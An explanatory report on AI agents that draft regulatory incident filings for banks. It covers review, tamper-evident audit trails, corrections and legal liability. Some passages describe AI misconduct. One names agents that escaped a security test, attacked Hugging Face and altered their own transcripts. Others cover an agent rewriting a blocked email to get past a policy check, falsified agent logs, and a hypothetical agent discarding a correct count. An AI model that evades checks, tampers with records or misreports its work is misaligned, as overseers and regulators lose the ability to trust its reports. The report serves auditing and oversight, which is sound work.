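A ratio of three means little without the share of teams in each group that reported a fine and the number that answered. Rates of 3% and 1% give the same ratio as 60% and 20%. Suppose six of 50 teams reported a fine in one group and two of 50 did in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With 500 teams in each group and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

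Even a large sample wouldn't prove that skipping checks causes fines. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss deadlines unrelated to AI. A company that operates in 40 countries faces more regulators than a company in one, and may also rely more on AI to keep up. Some fines may predate the company's use of AI. A fine can also lead a company to start checking, which would make checking look less useful than it is.

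The survey is also about guidance on regulations, mostly in areas such as the environment and workplace safety, so it provides little evidence about incident notifications. A better study would trace each fine to the statement that caused it, then establish whether AI wrote that statement and whether a person checked it. Checking probably prevents some fines, but the survey can't show how many.

### The argument for filing without review

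If a careful review takes two hours, a company could avoid the delay by letting the agent file the report without one. D3 Security makes a version of this argument for DORA. It claims that manual work can't meet the four-hour limit, and that its product, Morpheus AI, gets from the first alert to a filed report in about 40 minutes. The process includes human approval, but in D3's example of a ransomware attack on a European bank, the analyst has only three minutes for it, which is enough to check one claim if each takes three minutes.

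D3 Security's own figures contradict the claim about manual work:

| Step | Manual time |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 15–30 minutes |
| Investigation | 30–60 minutes |
| Classification | 10–15 minutes |
| Writing the report | 10–20 minutes |
| Management review | 10 minutes |
| Total | 75–135 minutes |

Even the slowest case leaves an hour and three-quarters of a four-hour window. In the ransomware example, the attack starts at 02:00, and staff classify it at 04:00 and file the notification at 04:45. Under DORA, the four hours run from classification, so the notification is due at 08:00. D3 Security calls the filing 45 minutes late, but it would be on time even if the four hours ran from detection, as the paper sometimes states.

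The paper also cites a 2024 European Central Bank source for its statement that most institutions consistently miss the window. DORA has applied only since January 2025, so no bank could have missed a DORA deadline in 2024. D3 Security is more candid about its product's limits, acknowledging that the system can invent plausible reasoning. It expects early classifications to be 90–95% accurate and recommends that senior analysts review the critical ones.

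A better argument for automatic filing than D3 Security's is that reviewers may not have time to check every notification before the deadline. Several incidents may happen at once, or one incident may require notifications in several countries while the only qualified reviewers are repairing systems. Filing without review then avoids a certain breach of the deadline, and the notification might be entirely correct. The bank can also withdraw a false alarm by reclassifying the incident.

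However, the four hours start only when the bank classifies the incident. If a person classifies it, someone is already at work and can read a short notification. If the bank lets the agent classify incidents at night with nobody on duty, it should have the agent call someone before it classifies an incident. The bank must also classify incidents promptly, but a phone call takes only a few minutes.

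Filing early also brings forward the deadline for DORA's intermediate report, because the 72 hours allowed for it run from submission of the first notification. If the agent had filed at 15:05, rather than the bank at 18:30, the bank would have had almost three and a half hours less for its later investigation. The supervisor might also have acted on a description that nobody at the bank had read.

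The first notification can be short and incomplete, which removes much of the time pressure. Staff can verify most of the form's general information, such as the bank's name and contact details, before any incident. The client count and downtime can wait for the intermediate report. If the bank includes only what the form requires, the notification might contain 12 new claims instead of 40, and staff could check all of them in 36 minutes.

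In the rare case that nobody can spare even that, the bank could let the agent file a minimal notice 15 minutes before the deadline unless a person has already approved or stopped it. A program would fill in the verified times and contact details, and a fixed sentence would state that the bank is still investigating the cause. The notice should go out only if a person has already classified the incident as major. The bank should treat every automatic filing as a staffing failure and investigate it, because otherwise reviewers will learn that they can wait for the agent to file.

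## Keeping an audit trail that others can verify

Months after the Frankfurt bank files a notification, an authority may ask where a number in it came from. By then the reviewer may have left, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The bank's answer will depend on its audit trail, the record of sources, actions, drafts, edits and approvals from which someone can reconstruct the filing.

### One number through the whole record

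Suppose the bank's GDPR notification about the exposed account statements includes the words "1,240 customers affected". The bank didn't have this number on Monday evening. The supplier sends its log of statement views on Wednesday, and the agent works out the number from that. To reconstruct the claim later, the bank needs all of the following:

| What to keep | Entry for "1,240 customers affected" |
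|---|---|
| Source record and retrieval time | Supplier's log of statement views, received on 9 December at 10:25, with an unchanged copy |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, reasoning setting and version of the agent's software |
| Instructions | Full prompt and the list of records the agent could open |
| First query and result | Count of accounts whose statements another client opened: 1,310 |
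| First draft | "1,310 customers affected" |
| Human edit | Reviewer notes at 11:30 that some customers have two accounts, and asks for a count of customers |
| Second query and result | 1,240 customers, with the number of views examined and no errors |
| Second draft | "1,240 customers affected" |
| Approval | Approver's name, 14:30, and the exact text and sources on the screen |
| Submission | Copy of the form as sent, and the authority's receipt |

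With only the form and the second query, the bank could show that 1,240 is right but couldn't explain why an earlier draft, which someone may already have emailed to a board member, gives 1,310.

An auditor usually starts from a sentence in the finished report and works back to the evidence. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a software library for doing this. Each log entry lists the earlier entries it depends on, so a program can follow the links from a conclusion to its source documents and show who approved the conclusion. In a log of 100,000 entries, the longest possible trace took about a tenth of a second.

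The trail should include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

Some steps leave no trace unless the bank arranges to record them. When a session gets too long for the model, the agent's software may replace older text with a summary, which can drop an instruction such as "answer 'unknown' if the records don't contain a fact". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging what each summary kept and dropped, and storing the full text. When an agent runs a script, the log may show the command but not what it did. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that compares the working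 folder before and after each command to see which files changed.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to it. Each entry has a hash, a code that a program calculates from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Most real logs use a method called SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. A simplified version that shows the principle could triple the previous hash, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last four digits.

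| Entry | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says 124 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's log arrives at 10:25 | 1025 | 1025 |
| 2. Query counts 1,240 customers | 3 × 1025 + 1240 = 4315 | 3 × 1025 + 124 = 3199 |
| 3. Approver signs off at 14:30 | 3 × 4315 + 1430 = 14375, so 4375 | 3 × 3199 + 1430 = 11027, so 1027 |

Suppose an employee later changes 1,240 to 124 to make the breach look smaller:

1. If the employee changes only the number, a program that checks the log calculates 3199 for entry 2 and finds 4315 stored there.
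2. If the employee also replaces that stored hash, entry 3 no longer fits, because its hash depends on 4315.
3. If the employee recalculates entry 3 as well, the whole chain fits again, but it now ends in 1027.

Only someone who noted the original final hash, 4375, can tell that the third version of the log has been changed. So the bank must keep a copy of the latest hash where neither the agent nor its operators can alter it, for example with the bank's external auditor. With this toy arithmetic, a forger could also adjust another entry until the chain ended in 4375 again, but SHA-256 makes that practically impossible.

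Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested hash-chained logs of 10,000 entries by altering them at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the end of the log, because the last entry has no successor whose hash could stop matching. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log with a different history, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the logs with hashes published outside the system exposed every case.

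An agent may tamper with its own audit trail. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that independent investigators documented that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts.

The chain adds too little time and storage to justify leaving it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, not counting the source files. Nakrani's library checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds. The systems' own developers made both measurements, mostly on artificial data, but a bank would not notice the delay unless it was a thousand times longer than they reported.

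### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

A digital signature shows who wrote an entry, which a hash chain doesn't. Only the holder of a secret key can create the signature, but anyone can check it. If the approver signs the exact form, an administrator can't add an approval in her name afterwards. The agent must have no access to her key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges in *NovaFabric* that someone who holds the key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

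Trusted timestamps prevent backdating. The bank controls its own clocks, so it could write an entry on Friday and date it Wednesday. To rule this out, it sends the entry's hash to an outside timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the entry. As Brömme points out, the timestamp proves only that the entry existed by that time. If the incident manager decides at 13:00 that an outage is major but records the decision at 15:00, the timestamp will be accurate, but a DORA deadline calculated from it will be wrong.

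Write-once storage protects against loss by blocking all changes and deletions until a set date. A hash chain can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage doesn't check whether entries are accurate, so it preserves false ones too.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two organisations have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be the simplest choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues see a case for publishing hashes on a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A bank and its supervisor can agree on a timestamping authority, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

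### Why the agent shouldn't be the only one keeping a log

All these measures protect entries after they are written. They don't help if the agent's software leaves something out or writes something false.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The researchers then added a hash chain to one coding agent's log and made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 falsified logs passed the hash chain's check.

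Logs also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked calls the model had made, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 logs and asked three models and a human panel to identify the altered logs. The most reliable model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones. The panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

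The researchers got much better results from a separate program that recorded all traffic between the agent's software and the model, every process started, and every file changed. When they compared this record with the agent's log, using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set of runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs until the researchers added exceptions to the rules. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a bank would have to test such a comparison on its own agent.

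The bank already has some independent records. Its database server can log each query, and the data protection authority issues a receipt for each notification. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show how such records can settle a claim. A firm states that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent, an approval server and the mail gateway each keep a log:

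- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment's hash, so the approval is genuine.
- For another, someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval. This one email refutes the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.
- The agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four.

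The Frankfurt bank should likewise store approvals in a system that the agent can't write to, and include the hash of the exact form in each approval. If anyone changes the figure of 1,240 after the approver has signed, the hash of the submitted form won't match the one in the approval.

### What an intact log can't prove

If the supplier's log leaves out views from the bank's mobile app, the figure of 1,240 is too low. The bank's trail would still be complete, and every hash, signature and timestamp would verify. To find the error, someone would have to compare the supplier's log with another source, such as the app's own records.

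A model's account of its reasoning is also weak evidence. An agent may write "I counted each customer once", but it generates that sentence the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not describe what happened. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's agent, for example, listed sources it had retrieved only after scoring. The query and its result are better evidence because another person can rerun the query.

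Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between models and versions and partly because some providers may forbid customers to store it. A bank may still want to keep the reasoning as a lead for investigators, but should label it as the agent's own statement, because readers easily confuse such statements with independent evidence. The models that examined logs for Dai and colleagues overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words.

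Running the agent again won't settle the matter either, because its answers vary between runs, the provider may have changed the model, and the agent's tools may return newer data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried to avoid these problems by replaying runs with the model's stored responses. None of the ten test scenarios needed a live model during replay, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the system did not replay the tools' stored results. The recordings contained about 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced.

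The bank should therefore save every output when the agent produces it, rather than count on regenerating it later. The number itself is easier to reproduce, because an ordinary query on an unchanged copy of the supplier's log should return 1,240 every time.

### Personal data, retention and legal privilege

The evidence for "1,240 customers affected" includes the identities of 1,240 people whose privacy the bank has already failed to protect. Copying their names into a log that nobody can delete would put their privacy at further risk. The log should contain only a hash of the supplier's file, and the file itself should be kept in encrypted storage.

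A hash doesn't always hide the data it was calculated from. If the log contains the hash of a single client number, anyone with a list of the bank's client numbers can hash each one and look for a match. The program should therefore combine the number with a secret value before hashing it.

Encryption also helps when the bank has to erase personal data but keep the chain intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that deletes the encrypted content of old entries but leaves their hashes in place, and logs the deletion as a new entry. The chain can still be verified afterwards. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

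An auditor should receive only the log entries they need. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system encrypts each entry with its own key, so the bank can disclose entries one at a time. It also combines the hashes of each batch of entries in pairs until only one hash is left, which lets the auditor confirm that an entry belongs to the log without seeing the others. The protection is limited because all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key. If a court orders the bank to hand over that key, every entry in the batch can be decrypted.

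PCI DSS requires audit logs to be kept for at least 12 months, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The bank can delete the supplier's file earlier than the form, the query and the result, but after that nobody can repeat the count. Before deleting the file, the bank should have someone outside the incident team run the query again and sign the result.

Legal advice needs separate treatment because in many countries a company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, a protection known as legal privilege. Its scope varies, and in EU competition investigations it doesn't cover in-house lawyers. If the trail saves every comment on a draft, it will include the lawyer's comments, and the bank could lose the protection in some courts by giving the whole trail to an auditor. The log could record that a lawyer reviewed the draft at 13:10 and changed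 one sentence, while the advice stays in a separate file. Discussing the count of 1,240 with a lawyer doesn't make the count itself privileged.

### What rules require and what is only proposed

Rules already in force require companies to keep and protect records but generally let them choose how. Auditors apply their usual tests of evidence.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
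|---|---|---|
| DORA and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 | Recording all ICT-related incidents; protecting logs against tampering and deletion; synchronising clocks | In force |
| GDPR, Article 33(5) | Documenting the facts, effects and remedies of every personal data breach, so that the authority can check compliance | In force |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10.5.1 | Keeping audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available | In force for firms that handle card data |
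| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs in high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard on logging by AI systems | Awaiting approval |

Zhao gives the status of the two draft standards as of September. None of the rules in force requires a company to link its log entries by hash or to keep an agent's prompts. Article 12 of the AI Act won't change this for most compliance agents, because drafting notifications probably doesn't count as a high-risk use.

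*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless its author renews it. Each entry must have 12 fields, including the time, the agent's version, the action, its outcome and the previous entry's hash. If a rule blocks a decision, the software must log the block before the action would have run, because an entry written later can't prove that the rule stopped anything.

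Sharif's draft makes the model's name and the hashes of its input and output optional, so a log could conform to the draft and still be useless for reconstructing the bank's number. The draft also gives an outdated start date, August 2026, for the AI Act's logging duty.

SCITT, which the IETF approved as a proposed standard in June 2026, is a more mature basis. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how a company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the submission against its registration policy, adds it to a log that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt. The bank could register the hash of its notification and give the authority the receipt. SCITT was designed for software supply chains, but one IETF draft adapts it to records of an agent's actions.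 Another would link a user's request to the permissions the agent received and the actions it took.

Two older standards can describe where a document came from. PROV, from the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for links such as "this notification derives from that query result", and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system uses it. C2PA attaches signed information about a file's origin to the file itself. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that C2PA can tie a document to the agent that produced it, but that no such record can prove why the agent acted that way.

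Evaluation of these designs has barely begun. Brömme's proposal, the closest to regulatory reporting, includes no tests. The systems with measurements were run on coding tasks or artificial data, so there is still no published figure for how often an auditor could reconstruct a real notification from one of these logs.

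## Correcting a wrong filing and answering for it

A good audit trail lets the Frankfurt bank trace how it arrived at a wrong number, but the authorities will rely on that number until the bank corrects it. On Wednesday 9 December, the bank told the data protection authority that the faulty update had exposed the account statements of 1,240 customers. It repeated the figure in Thursday's DORA intermediate report. The following Tuesday, an engineer compares the supplier's log with the mobile app's records and finds that the log left out every statement viewed in the app and that the true figure is 12,400.

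### How each law handles corrections

DORA has no separate correction form. Under the European Commission's rules on the template, a bank that submits an intermediate or final report must update anything in its earlier reports that has changed. It can't wait until the final report to make a correction, because the Commission's rules on time limits require an updated intermediate report "without undue delay".

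Neither set of rules explains what to do if someone finds a mistake after the final report is filed. The duty to report accurately still applies, so the bank should contact its supervisor and offer to submit the final report again. Some firms have already sent several initial, intermediate or final reports, and the ESAs had to mark the latest version when they prepared their data.

A bank can also withdraw a report by reclassifying the incident as non-major, but only if the incident never met the criteria. Suppose a bank reports a three-hour outage because it believes 31,000 of its 240,000 clients were affected, then finds that it counted repeated attempts as separate clients. If the real number is 20,000, or about 8%, and the outage met no threshold other than downtime, the bank can reclassify it. The bank can't reclassify the outage if the 31,000 was right and the service recovered soon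 afterwards.

An agent could easily confuse an incident that never met the reporting criteria with one that no longer meets them. Article 5 of the Commission's rules on the template allows reclassification only if the incident "at no time fulfilled" the criteria. The instructions for the field where the bank explains the reclassification are looser, and call for the reason the incident "does not fulfil, and is not expected to fulfil" them. An agent that reads only the field instructions might withdraw a report on any incident that has ended.

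The GDPR's rule on reporting in phases covers missing information but doesn't mention mistakes. In practice the bank would correct a mistake the same way, by sending a supplement to its first notification.

Under the instructions to Item 1.05 of Form 8-K in the United States, a listed company that doesn't yet know something the item requires must say so in the filing, then file an amendment within four business days of determining the missing information. The instructions don't cover a wrong figure that the company presented as complete. But when the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it reminded companies that they may have a duty to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it.

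That duty depends on whether the error matters to investors. Item 1.05 requires the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, not a customer count as such. For a large bank, a rise from 1,240 to 12,400 customers may not affect the share price. If it does, a listed American bank that confirmed the new figure on Tuesday 15 December would be prudent to amend its filing by Monday 21 December, as it would for missing information.

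### From 1,240 to 12,400

The bank should first make sure the new number is right, because a tenfold difference looks like a typing error and a second correction would be more embarrassing than the first. But this check should take hours rather than days. If the bank is sure the number exceeds 12,000 but is still removing duplicates, it can report "more than 12,000" as an estimate.

The supplement to the data protection authority could read:

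> Our notification of 9 December stated that 1,240 customers were affected. The correct number is 12,400. We based the first count on a supplier's log that left out statements viewed in our mobile app. We discovered this on 15 December at 10:00 and confirmed the new count at 13:20. We are contacting the other 11,160 customers today.

A correction gives the old number, the new one, the reason for the change and the time the error was discovered. An agent asked to "update the notification" might only replace the figure, and the authority's staff could then miss the change.

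The error affects the DORA report differently because the form's field for affected clients covers the whole incident, including people who couldn't make transfers. Suppose the outage stopped 90,000 clients from making transfers, including 900 of the 1,240 customers first reported in the data breach and 9,000 of the corrected 12,400. With each client counted once, the correction raises the total from 90,340 to 93,400. A tenfold error in the data breach figure changes this field by about 3%, so a program that looks for large differences between versions of the form would probably miss it. The error is much more visible in the free-text description of data losses.

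| Document | What it contained | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR notification | 1,240 customers | A supplement gives 12,400 and revises the likely consequences and the measures taken |
| DORA intermediate report | 1,240 in the description of data losses; 90,340 affected clients in total | An updated report gives 12,400 and 93,400, with the reason under "other relevant information" |
| Letters to customers | Went to 1,240 people | The bank writes to 11,160 more if the breach is likely to put them at high risk (Article 34 of the GDPR) |
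| Supplier's NIS2 final report | Not yet filed | The supplier uses the correct number |
| Board paper, insurance claim and press statement | 1,240 customers | The bank sends each recipient a dated correction |

If the bank sends the updated DORA report on 15 December, that also moves the final report's deadline from Monday 11 January to Friday 15 January.

Searching for "1,240" won't find every copy of the figure. A German document will write it as "1.240", a presentation may say "about 1,200", and a briefing for the board may state that the breach affected 0.5% of online clients. If the audit trail records which documents drew on the original query, the bank can follow those links to find all of them.

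The agent's own document store is easy to overlook. If the old notification stays there unmarked, the agent may retrieve it months later and tell a business customer that the breach affected 1,240 people. The bank should keep the original as evidence but remove it from the files the agent can search.

### Who answers for the error

The bank answers to the authorities for a wrong filing, even if an agent wrote it. Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. Article 19 applies the same principle to firms that outsource the reporting itself. The GDPR places the duty to notify on the company that decides how and why to use the data, which here is the bank. Fines for breaking the notification rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

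DORA gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk, and supervisors can penalise its members if national law makes them responsible for a breach. A director who let the agent file without any controls is more likely to be penalised than the employee who approved 1,240 after a reasonable check. In the United States, chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify annual and quarterly reports. They don't certify Form 8-K, but someone could copy a false number from it into a report they do certify.

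The auditor is responsible for its own report but not for an incident notification, on which it gives no opinion. A SOC 2 report must describe certain serious incidents. If the supplier's next report repeats the figure of 1,240, the supplier's management is responsible for that description, and the auditor is responsible for how it examined the description. If the auditor later learns of facts that might have changed its report, the AICPA's standards require it to respond. An auditor who signed without testing anything, as critics allege happened in the Delve affair, would be in a much worse position.

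The bank may have claims against two other companies. The IT supplier provided an incomplete log, and the GDPR requires its contract with the bank to include help with breach notifications. The agent's vendor is usually harder to hold responsible, because software contracts often exclude any promise of accurate output and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the bank pays €60,000 a year, that cap would cover 0.6% of a €10 million fine, and national law may not let the bank recover a fine at all. Deloitte Australia's client likewise got back only part of the fee it had paid.

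The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so the bank couldn't claim under it. A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can ask for a higher liability cap for errors in regulatory filings, advance notice of model changes, and access to the agent's logs during a correction.

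### An estimate, a careless statement and a lie

The same wrong figure can be lawful, negligent or criminal, depending on what people at the bank knew and how they worded it.

Suppose the bank wrote "about 1,240, based on the supplier's log; we have not yet checked the mobile app". This is an honest estimate, which both DORA and the GDPR allow. The statement was true on 9 December and gave the authority a reason to expect the figure to change.

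If the bank instead wrote "1,240 customers affected" and nobody asked what the log covered, the statement was careless, which can be enough for a fine. In its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that two parts of the Securities Act's main fraud provision require only negligence. Those parts apply to statements made in the offer or sale of securities.

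A manager who knows the figure is 12,400 and has the agent file 1,240 is lying. The broader US fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires an intent to deceive, which most federal appeals courts take to include recklessness. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the GDPR, intent can increase the fine. DORA lets each member state decide whether to impose criminal penalties, so the test for a knowingly false report depends on national law.

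An honest estimate doesn't stay honest indefinitely. Once the engineer has found the missing views, leaving the old number in place becomes a choice.

Another, less familiar problem arises when an agent finds the right number but doesn't report it. Suppose the agent had queried the app's records on 9 December, obtained 12,400, and discarded the result because it conflicted with the supplier's log. It would be hard to prove that the bank lied, because nobody there knew the right number. But the bank's own log would show that it had the right number when it filed the wrong one, which would make its checks look careless.

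### The SEC's cases

The SEC's settlements of October 2024 show what regulators have objected to in incident disclosures. They involved four technology companies that had learned in 2020 or 2021 of intrusions by the hackers probably behind the attack on SolarWinds, a software maker whose updates had spread malicious code to its customers. The blogger Dissent (2024), in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reprinted the SEC's announcement, which gives these findings:

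| Company | What it told investors | What it knew or left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | An intrusion had happened | $995,000 |
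| Mimecast | An attack had happened | What kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

The SEC also charged Unisys with having inadequate procedures for deciding what to disclose. All four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The charges were for negligence, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The orders don't cite the 2023 disclosure rules because the conduct predated them, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024).

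None of these cases was about AI, but agents can easily make the same kinds of misstatement. An agent that reuses last year's risk section would repeat Unisys's error. Avaya's "limited number" resembles the unsourced "small number of clients" in the bank's first draft.

US policy has since become more lenient. Two of the five SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements at the time and accused the agency of judging the companies in hindsight. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, and in November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest without a settlement (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). The dismissed claims included one that the company's first Form 8-K after the attack was incomplete. The judge held that such statements must be read in the context of an ongoing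 investigation.

The part of the case that survived the 2024 ruling matters most for compliance agents, because it concerned a standing statement on SolarWinds' website about its password rules and access controls. Companies don't write such pages under a four-hour deadline, so they have little excuse for getting them wrong. The ruling shows that a company can be sued over such a statement, but not that this one was false. The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds followed several of the practices it had described.

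Tannenbaum and Rudawski expect the SEC to concentrate on serious misstatements that harm investors. But dismissing the SolarWinds case doesn't bind the agency in others. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* quotes the SEC's caveat that the dismissal "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a careless filing from December 2026 could come before commissioners appointed by the next president. Other regulators and shareholders can act in the meantime.

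The disclosure rule, Item 1.05, remains in force for now but may change. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters about a petition to abolish it, although the SEC doesn't appear to have proposed this. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a much wider overhaul of company disclosures, with some final rules expected in early 2027.

### What regulators have told firms about AI-written filings

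The closest official guidance applies existing duties to the person or firm that files. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told applicants that whoever signs a document must check it, and that assuming an AI tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry. The same year FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on managing the technology risks of AI under DORA.

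None of these documents sets an error rate that an agent must meet or specifies how a person must review an AI-drafted incident notification. It is also unclear whether any regulator has penalised a company over such a notification. Before an incident occurs, a bank that wants certainty could ask its supervisor whether it should disclose that an agent drafted a report.
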